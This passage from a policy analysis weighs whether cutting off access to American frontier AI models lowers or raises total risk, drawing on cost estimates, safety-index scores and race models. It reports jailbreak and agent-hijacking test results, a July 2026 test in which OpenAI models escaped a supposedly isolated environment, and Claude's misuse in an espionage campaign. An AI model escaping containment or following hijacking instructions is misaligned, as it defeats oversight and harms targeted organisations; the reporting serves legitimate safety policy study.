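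The evidence of lost access is stronger for September, when no such order was in force. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports later that month that AISI would not be able to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

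### Models released soon after the letter

Graylin and Rosenwasser present three models as responses to the June order. The Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the letter, and promised users access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later. The Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu Ultra by the end of the month and advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

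The order cannot have led Zhipu to train GLM-5.2, because no company can train a large language model overnight. Zhipu had been publishing open-weight models since 2022, and judging by its version number, GLM-5.2 appears to be an update to the GLM-5 series. The order may have influenced the release date or the advertising, but the date could also be a coincidence.

Rio adapted its model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen rather than developing one independently. Adapting a model takes much less time than training one, but a city government is unlikely to have planned, completed and published the work within two days. Sakana had at most 18 days between the letter and Fugu Ultra's release. That might be long enough to adapt or combine existing models, but not to design and train a frontier model from scratch.

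The three releases show that developers saw a commercial opportunity in the cut-off. American companies saw one too. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". If enough customers followed this advice, the extra revenue could later pay for new training. To show that the order caused new training, researchers would need to find projects that began after 12 June and would not have happened without it.

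### How governments responded

Governments' existing AI programmes raise the same problem of timing. All the commitments below were public before the order or within days of it:

| Government | Main commitment | Announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission, about $1.25 billion | March 2024 | Computing power and new models |
| Canada | C$2 billion | April 2024 | Computing power for Canadian companies and researchers |
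| European Union | InvestAI, with a target of €200 billion | February 2025 | AI investment, including four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each |
| South Korea | National model competition | 2025 | Training new models from scratch |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion over five years | December 2025 | Domestic models and computing power |
| Australia | National AI plan | December 2025 | Mainly data centres, wider use of AI and safety |
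| United Kingdom | £1.6 billion | By June 2026 | Investment in AI companies and hardware |

India and South Korea were already funding the training of new models, and Japan planned to. India chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to develop a national model. South Korea strictly enforced its from-scratch rule, dropping Naver Cloud in January 2026 partly because the company had used a component of Qwen. Canada and the EU focused mostly on computing power that companies could use for training. The EU's €200 billion is a target for combined public and private investment, so a large part of it is only planned.

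The order may have persuaded some of these governments to spend more or protected their programmes from cuts, but it cannot have been the reason they started. A government that decided in July to train a new model would have had little to show by December, because budgets and large chip orders take time. Spending in 2027 will be a better test of the order's effect.

Two other European initiatives were still at the planning stage in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a coalition, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. The European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI. RUSI expects the cut-off to strengthen the push for sovereign AI. That is plausible, but the Commission had promised its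 law in April 2025, more than a year before the cut-off.

Several governments tried to secure access to American models instead. The EU had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos. Chatham House says Anthropic made an offer in early June, which the order cancelled days later. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), however, reports that the European Commission had just gained access to Anthropic's latest models. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. RUSI says the leaders' meeting with Amodei and other AI executives was inconclusive.

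Britain reportedly asked for an exemption as well. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph article in which an anonymous source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. The minister who spoke in the Lords said only that Britain was in touch with the US government.

In the same debate Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister did not commit to this. She said the government wanted Britain to control technologies that other countries could not do without, especially AI hardware. If that worked, Britain could discourage a cut-off without a frontier model of its own, because the United States would also have something to lose.

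### What it costs to train a frontier model

Tarassenko's estimate is realistic for some kinds of model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a particular field at less than $10 million. They estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would have cost single-digit millions in 2026. But training a frontier model in 2026 cost hundreds of millions, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027.

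A rough calculation explains such sums. The abandoned US export rule of January 2025 applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which can serve as a low estimate for a frontier model's final training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million, which Britain could easily afford from its £1.6 billion. Its largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 chips of similar power and would need about 18 months to finish the run if it did nothing else.

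However, the final training run is only part of the cost. Developers also run many experiments to decide how to train the model, and they need data and experienced staff. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute a quarter to half of development costs to research staff. A country that bought the same amount of computing but used older methods would get a weaker model. Cheaper computing would make training more affordable for middle powers (countries with substantial resources but no frontier developer), but it would not give them the leading laboratories' know-how. Woodward and Rogoyski say money alone does not buy that know-how.

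Other constraints could be harder to overcome than the price. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, roughly 25 to 35 times as much as Isambard-AI. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, and Europe imports its AI chips. The supply of researchers may be improving, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 80% fall in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States in 2025. But some who stay away may have never trained a frontier model, and others may work for American companies abroad.

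### Reaching today's level late

A country with a modest budget can eventually train a model as good as today's best, but by then the leaders will have better ones. The delay depends on how fast the leaders' spending grows and how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach.

Let F be the current cost of training a frontier model and B the country's annual training budget. Suppose frontier training costs grow by a factor of g each year, while better methods cut the cost of matching an older model by a factor of d each year. A country that is L years behind can afford the model its budget allows when

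B = F / (g × d)^L

The leading model of L years ago was cheaper to train than today's by a factor of g^L, and newer methods have since cut the cost of matching it by a further factor of d^L. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, d is about 2.8. A reasonable value for g, the yearly growth factor of frontier costs, is 3, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's range.

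If F is $500 million and B is $50 million, the country will be about 13 months behind. Doubling its budget to $100 million would shorten the lag by only about four months. If it keeps spending $50 million a year, it will fall roughly six months further behind each year. To stay 13 months behind, it would have to triple its budget every year, reaching $1.35 billion after three years.

This calculation depends on how fast leaders' costs grow. If they grew by only 50% a year, the country, on a fixed budget, would fall another three to four months behind each year instead of six. Woodward and Rogoyski think growth in frontier computing may already be slowing because developers are running into limits on power, capital and data. But the formula also assumes that the country learns each new method as soon as the leaders start using it. If companies keep their methods secret, the real delay will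 be longer.

The price of using a trained model at a given level of performance has also fallen very fast, but the cost of training a comparable model may not have fallen as quickly. Lower running costs would help a middle power that had its own model. They also make it cheaper to run an open-weight model, which weakens the case for a middle power training its own.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are credibly on course to develop frontier models on their own. They still think a model that lags the leaders could do much of the routine work of cyber defence, such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first. For most middle powers, the critics' second link therefore holds for a model at last year's level but not for one that keeps up with the frontier. A lagging model adds less danger than a frontier model would, especially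 if similar open-weight models are already free to download.

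## Whether excluded developers have weaker safety norms

A model that lags behind the frontier can still be dangerous if its developer tests it poorly or does little to prevent misuse. China's main developers, which face more restrictions than any others, have weaker safety norms than the leading American companies. But Mistral in France and xAI in the United States score about as badly, although no government has singled them out for exclusion. Exclusion is therefore probably not the main cause of weak norms, though it may hinder outsiders from testing a model before release.

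### How nine developers compare

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The areas cover matters such as testing, safeguards, risk policies, openness to outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the overall score is the average across the areas.

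| Developer | Overall score | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Reported outside testing before release | Published risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Some | No | Yes |
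| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | No |

The top four companies all published results from tests of whether their models could help with biological or cyber attacks. Zhipu reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as a sign of skill rather than as part of a risk assessment. OpenAI gave at least one outside tester more than two weeks with a model before release, and supplied versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. None of the nine companies, including the top four, had independent experts check its own safety evaluations.

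Good written safety practices do not guarantee safe results. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing may get the same F as one that doesn't test at all. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire, so the low scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek partly reflect missing information. Disclosure matters less for the "current harms" grade, which the experts based mainly on safety benchmarks and real incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C- there, better than Meta (D-), xAI (F) or Mistral (F). DeepSeek got a D-.

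### What government testers found

Direct tests of the models avoid some of these problems. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most resistant model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in, for example, an email to divert a model from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

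Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did considerably better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded.

GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to write working exploits for ten software flaws, a task that could take up to 300 turns. The requests were not openly malicious, and legitimate security researchers do similar work, so developers have to decide which users to trust as well as which requests to block. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

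British and American testers jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month. It trailed the best closed models in tests on browser flaws. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so real companies should be harder targets. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

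These capability tests measured the most the models could do, so the American models ran without their system-level safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests. The results therefore do not show that an ordinary customer could get an American model to attack a network. An attacker may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI left the American companies' safeguards on and hosted GLM-5.2 itself, without extra filters. This is a realistic comparison for someone who downloads the weights, but it may understate the protection on Zhipu's own API.

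CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers many of the restrictions on Chinese companies. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the DeepSeek tests showed that "American AI dominates". British participation makes the Kimi results more credible, and Chinese testers have also found weak safeguards.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated nine as medium risk and four as lower risk. CAICT kept most of the detailed results anonymous, so customers could not use them to choose a safer model. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found most coding models insufficiently protected against use in cyberattacks.

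### What Chinese rules require

China requires public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and filing. The United States has no equivalent requirement. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, 988 services had completed the filing by 30 June 2026. Companies that break China's AI and data rules risk fines, suspension or removal from app stores.

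Developers generally follow a national technical standard to prepare for the assessment. The 2024 version listed 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. A model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more questions, and refuse at least 95% of a separate list of forbidden questions. Passing requires real work on safeguards, but a model that refuses to discuss banned political subjects could still help someone write an exploit.

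The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the extreme risks of frontier models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities that could make a model dangerous, but it requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. China's filing rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover copies of a model that people download and run abroad.

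Official guidance goes further than the law. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, calls for regular safety testing and warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 China's main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Measures issued that April require companies to create ethics committees that review AI projects, the same newsletter reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

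China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. A second round in 2025 gave slightly more attention to frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab went further by publishing its own risk policy and the results of its frontier-risk tests. It worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and drew on international practice. A Chinese laboratory can therefore adopt the kind of policy that the leading American companies have, though the best-known Chinese companies have not done so.

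### Developers with access and weak norms

The index scores allow a rough test of whether exclusion matters, but the result depends on the comparison group. The excluded developers Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek average 0.74. Comparing them with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32, would suggest that exclusion lowers a developer's score by about 1.6 points. Comparing them with Meta, xAI and Mistral, which average 0.77, would suggest that it makes almost no difference.

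The second comparison probably gives a better estimate of the effect of exclusion, because Zhipu, like Meta, xAI and Mistral, is trying to catch up with the leaders. There is little reason to think it would have behaved like Anthropic if it could have bought any chip and used any model. However, each group has only three members, and Meta contributes more than half of the second group's total, so the scores cannot rule out a moderate effect.

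xAI has a published risk policy, but no procedure in it connects the company's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of children. xAI can buy the best American chips and works under American law, so exclusion cannot explain any of this.

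Mistral agreed to publish a risk policy when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and it later signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By June 2026 it had not published a risk policy, and the experts thought its leaders consistently played down the dangers of frontier AI. The institute had finished collecting its evidence before Mistral, like everyone else, lost access to Fable 5 that month.

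There is less evidence on national AI projects, which the index does not cover. Two companies in such projects, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, signed the Seoul commitments and have published risk policies. This suggests that a country can pursue sovereign AI while its companies adopt the leaders' norms, at least in their stated policies. Many national projects adapt an open-weight model, so their safeguards also depend on what the original developer built in and how much the adaptation weakens it. Without tests like CAISI's for more of these models, it is hard to say whether they are safer than the Chinese ones.

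### Other causes of weak norms

Some of the difference in safeguards comes from open release. A developer that publishes weights cannot enforce filters on copies running on other people's computers, and users can remove the safeguards built into the model itself.

But openness does not explain why DeepSeek's models were so easy to jailbreak before anyone had altered them. CAISI's 2025 comparison included an open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the 8% figure is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three answered none. R1-0528 answered 94%. Openness does not explain a lack of testing either, since a developer that can't recall its model has more reason to test it before release.

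Chip shortages may have encouraged some Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, though the evidence for this is weak. If so, part of the harm from open release would be an effect of chip controls.

Money limits some companies more than others. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, less than it costs to train one frontier model, so it cannot easily support a large safety team. But investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies, and xAI has raised billions of dollars. Writing a risk policy also costs far less than training a model. Chip controls could still reduce safety testing somewhat by making computing more expensive, which would leave less money for tests.

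Companies that are behind may also feel they have no time for long tests. In its assessment of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best American models were about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and every week of testing adds to that gap. But a follower can learn from what has already happened with similar models. GLM-5.2 had about the same cyber abilities as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That experience may justify somewhat lighter testing, but not weaker safeguards, especially on a model that anyone can download.

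Competition has also affected the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. If exclusion created new rivals, it could lower safety norms even at companies that were never excluded. But most of the rivals so far started building models before they lost access.

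Differences in law explain part of the gap in published policies. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a risk policy and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The leading American companies already had such policies, but several published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Chinese law gives companies more reason to spend their compliance budgets on content controls. The Chinese government has its own political reasons for controlling content, so it would probably have written similar rules without American restrictions.

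Chinese institutions also seem to worry less about some of the dangers that American risk policies address. The think tank whose tests found weak safeguards in coding models ranked loss of human control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. A developer that agrees has little reason to test for loss of control. But opinions vary within China. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No other head of a company in the index signed it, and Zhipu still has no published risk policy.

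### Whether norms changed after exclusion

The best evidence that exclusion weakens safety norms would be a developer's norms weakening soon after it lost access, without a similar change at developers that kept it. Such evidence is hard to find because the main restrictions on China are older than most of the norms. Anthropic published the first of the current risk policies in September 2023, almost a year after the United States introduced its chip controls. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had ever officially served China.

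Zhipu comes closest to a usable case. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The following month it missed the deadline for publishing its risk policy. Mistral, which was not on the list, missed the same deadline, so the sanctions may not explain Zhipu's failure to publish.

Zhipu's later behaviour does not show a clear decline either. By December 2025 it had said it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Six months later Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Zhipu's overall grade did fall from D to D- between the 2025 and 2026 indexes. DeepSeek's fell from D to F, but so did xAI's, and Alibaba's stayed at D-. The institute had added indicators and an expert in the meantime,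 so small changes in grades may not reflect any change in the companies' behaviour.

Chinese safety efforts as a whole grew while the restrictions tightened. The 17 companies made their first voluntary commitments in December 2024, more than two years after the chip controls began and five months after OpenAI blocked Chinese API traffic. This growth makes a large general decline in Chinese safety norms unlikely, although the norms might have improved faster with closer ties to the leading companies. It does not show that exclusion improved them, because developers elsewhere were also doing more. Gomes cites a finding that the number of companies with published frontier risk policies more than doubled during 2025.

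### Exclusion from safety institutions

A developer that loses access to chips and models can still be in contact with the people who set safety norms. The Seoul commitments were open to Chinese companies, and Zhipu was among the first to sign, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, but that compliance was uneven worldwide. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has taken a public position on the EU's code of practice.

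Governments have left China out of some institutions, including the international network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China later formed its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says is widely viewed as a rival to American-led efforts. If the two groups develop separate tests and standards, it will become harder to compare models or agree on what counts as safe.

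Mistral shows that belonging to the right institutions does not guarantee good practice. Chinese researchers also still have other contacts, and restrictions on AI technology have not ended the exchange of ideas about its dangers, just as nuclear restrictions did not stop operators from sharing safety advice with India. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by experts from many countries, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs that report, took part in a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

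Exclusion seems most likely to do harm by making it harder for developers to get outside testing before release. Many of the evaluators that leading developers use are American or British. An American testing company has to consider export law before it works with a firm on the Entity List, and a Chinese developer may not want to show an unreleased model to a branch of the US Commerce Department. But Chinese companies could have CAICT or another domestic institution test their models and publish the results. xAI and Mistral haven't reported outside tests either, though they face no such legal barrier.

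Foreign evaluators can at least test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. UK AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to examine Kimi K3 in more depth once its weights were available. In this respect, excluded developers' models are easier to study than closed American ones, which AISI has struggled to get access to before launch.

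However, testing a model after its weights are released is too late to keep dangerous weights private. Kimi K3 was a partial exception because Moonshot offered it as a service first. The British and American testers published their results a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due, so Moonshot could still have delayed their release or strengthened the safeguards. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, which cannot stop an attacker who ignores it.

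Even a political agreement on joint testing would be hard to carry out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that China has a similar problem. Foreign testers have managed without joint testing because the strongest Chinese models were open. If Chinese developers start to close their best models, those testers will need the developers' cooperation, and exclusion could then hinder independent testing more than it does now.

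## When restriction lowers total risk, and how terms of access change the answer

Even if exclusion makes an outsider more likely to build a model and less careful with it, the fourth link in the critics' argument holds only if the added danger exceeds the harm the restriction prevents. Timing also matters, because a dangerous model that arrives two years later has two fewer years to do damage.

### A ten-year example

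Suppose a supplier leaves access to its frontier model open, and misuse of that model causes 1 unit of harm over ten years. An outsider also has a 40% chance of finishing its own system at the end of year 4. If it does, the system causes 1 unit of harm in each of the six remaining years. The expected total is

1 + (0.4 × 6 × 1) = 3.4

Now suppose the supplier restricts access and this prevents all the misuse. The outsider is more determined to build, so its chance of success rises to 70%, but without the foreign model's help it doesn't finish until the end of year 6. If its system is as safe as it would have been under open access, the expected total is

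0.7 × 4 × 1 = 2.8

In that case restriction lowers total risk. If exclusion makes the system 1.5 times as harmful, restriction raises the total to 4.2. The two policies carry equal risk when exclusion makes the system about 1.21 times as harmful (3.4/2.8). At 1.1 times, restriction is still the safer policy, even though the first three links of the critics' claim all hold.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to several of them. If restriction did not slow the outsider at all, the total would be 4.2 even if the outsider's system were equally safe. With an equally safe system, restriction has to delay the outsider by about 14 months to break even. With the full two-year delay, restriction still has to prevent at least 40% of the misuse.

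The example also leaves out people who use the model to protect themselves. If defenders' loss of access adds 0.6 units to total risk, the advantage of restriction disappears even when the outsider's system is equally safe. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which breaches cost over $2 million less on average at organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation for security. Those organisations probably spend more on security in general, and many of their tools are not frontier models, so they could lose only part of that saving if access were restricted.

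Ten years is an arbitrary cut-off, too. If misuse causes 0.1 units of harm a year and nothing else changes, restriction keeps total harm lower for 13 years when the outsider's own system would be equally safe. After that, the outsider's higher chance of building outweighs the delay. In practice, the yearly harm would probably fall as defenders adapted and similar models became freely available, which gives the early years more weight.

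### Which inputs the evidence constrains

The same calculation gives very different results for different outsiders. The break-even figure in the table is the factor by which exclusion would have to increase the harmfulness of the outsider's system before restriction raised total risk.

| Outsider | Chance of building with access | Chance without access | Delay from restriction | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
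| The example above | 40% | 70% | 2 years | 1.21 |
| A country with little capacity | 5% | 10% | 2 years | 3.25 |
| An established developer, slowed | 100% | 100% | 1 year | 1.40 |
| An established developer, not slowed | 100% | 100% | None | 1.17 |

The evidence is most informative about how likely excluded actors are to build their own models. Neither regional block seems to have created a new developer, and most countries cannot train a frontier model, so the second row describes far more excluded actors than the first. China's main developers belong in the last two rows because they were already building models before they lost access.

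Exclusion itself seems to make little difference to developers' safety norms, because excluded developers score about as badly as comparable companies that kept access. That suggests a figure close to 1, but the comparison covers too few companies to rule out 1.2 or even 1.5.

The length of the delay is less certain. Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. Restricting the use of a model slows them mainly if it stops distillation, and so far developers have found ways around such restrictions.

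Misuse is hard to measure, and restriction never prevents all of it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used deceptive prompts to make Claude run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had never officially offered Claude in China, so a regional restriction was already in place. Woodward and Rogoyski note that nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was.

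Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly harm from an outsider's system either. The estimate should count only the harm the system adds beyond what models already in circulation cause, and this added harm is small if free models are just as capable.

### When a lead makes developers more careful

A restriction might also change how the leading developer behaves. Holding rivals back might give the leader time for safety work, or it might make the rivalry more hostile and lead everyone to take more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*.

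Each team in their model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

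Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the laggard expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. It has no reason to do so as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If a restriction widens the lead to 0.3 and changes nothing else, safety rises to 0.6. But if the restriction also raises enmity to 0.8, safety is 0.375, slightly below its original level. A larger lead makes the leader safer only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion than the lead.

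Adding competitors raises the risk of disaster when all teams know each other's capabilities. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the modeled chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three. A restriction that creates a new frontier developer could therefore raise risk even if the newcomer is no more reckless than the others.

Knowing a rival's capability can also be dangerous. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster is only 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, because neither can tell whether it needs to cut corners.

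Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so the stronger competitor usually, but not always, wins. They found that races are often safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, where a tiny lead almost guarantees victory.

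The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and had 40 by the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four. Today foreign testers can measure how far behind the leading Chinese models are, because the weights are public. If exclusion led Chinese developers to close their models, American developers would be more likely to overestimate those models and hurry their own work.

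In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. This describes AI poorly, since a second-best AI system can still help an attacker. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause harm too, both sides became less careful, because each gained less from its own precautions. When enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows anyone's capability, their formula gives 45% less safety effort if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's than if only the winner's counts. This makes it more important to keep a shut-out rival in contact with other safety researchers.

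Whether such a rival cuts corners on safety depends on how hostile and how far behind it is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of international races, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids a risky technology until it catches up, but a very hostile one that is close behind gambles on it. By this reasoning, excluding China's leading developers is more dangerous than excluding a country with no developer near the frontier.

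There is weak experimental evidence that falling behind makes people more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people raced in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves raised that player's own chance of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often, but the effect was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers also looked for it only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. They found firmer evidence that players copied an opponent's unsafe moves, which suggests that a leader's caution may influence its rivals.

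A lead also helps only if it lasts and the leader uses it to improve safety. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads disappear within months, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He is arguing against dropping safety rules to stay ahead, but the point also applies to restrictions meant to preserve a lead. The July 2026 tests found a much larger gap in some cyber skills, so a lead can still leave time to repair software, but it is less likely to last the years that harder safety problems might need. The race models also assume a single prize for coming first, while real AI companies can make good money in second place, which should make them less desperate than the models predict.

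### Terms that keep some control and some customers

A supplier can also grant access with conditions. Suppose that in the ten-year example these conditions prevent 80% of the misuse. If the outsider accepts them and otherwise behaves as it would have under open access, the total is 0.2 + 2.4, or 2.6, compared with 3.4 under open access and 2.8 under exclusion with an equally safe system. If the conditions prevented less than 60% of the misuse, the total would be higher than under exclusion with an equally safe system.

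Vetted-user programmes, such as the one for Claude Mythos, are the most direct attempt to do this. Woodward and Rogoyski want suppliers to design them so that allied cyber security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to attacks keep their access even when a government orders a general cut-off. That would greatly reduce the harm to defenders. The June 2026 exemptions were a hurried version of this, limited to American organisations.

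Guarantees to allies can reduce the fear of a future cut-off, which can be enough to make a country build its own models. In the earlier build-or-buy example, building was the better choice once the chance of a lasting cut-off exceeded 25%, so a guarantee that lowered a country's estimate from 30% to 20% would remove its reason to build. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies ask for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. Advance consultation is probably the easiest to get. A remedy is more valuable because it gives the government offering the guarantee a stronger reason to keep its promise, but a government that wants to act fast in an emergency is unlikely to offer one.

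Shared safety research could make an outsider's system less harmful without giving it much new capability. If exclusion made the system 1.5 times as harmful and shared research cut that to 1.2 times, the total under restriction would fall from 4.2 to 3.36, just below the total for open access. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns of risk compensation, in which people take more risks with a technology once it becomes safer. A government that had avoided a dangerous system might deploy it after learning how to prevent the worst accidents.

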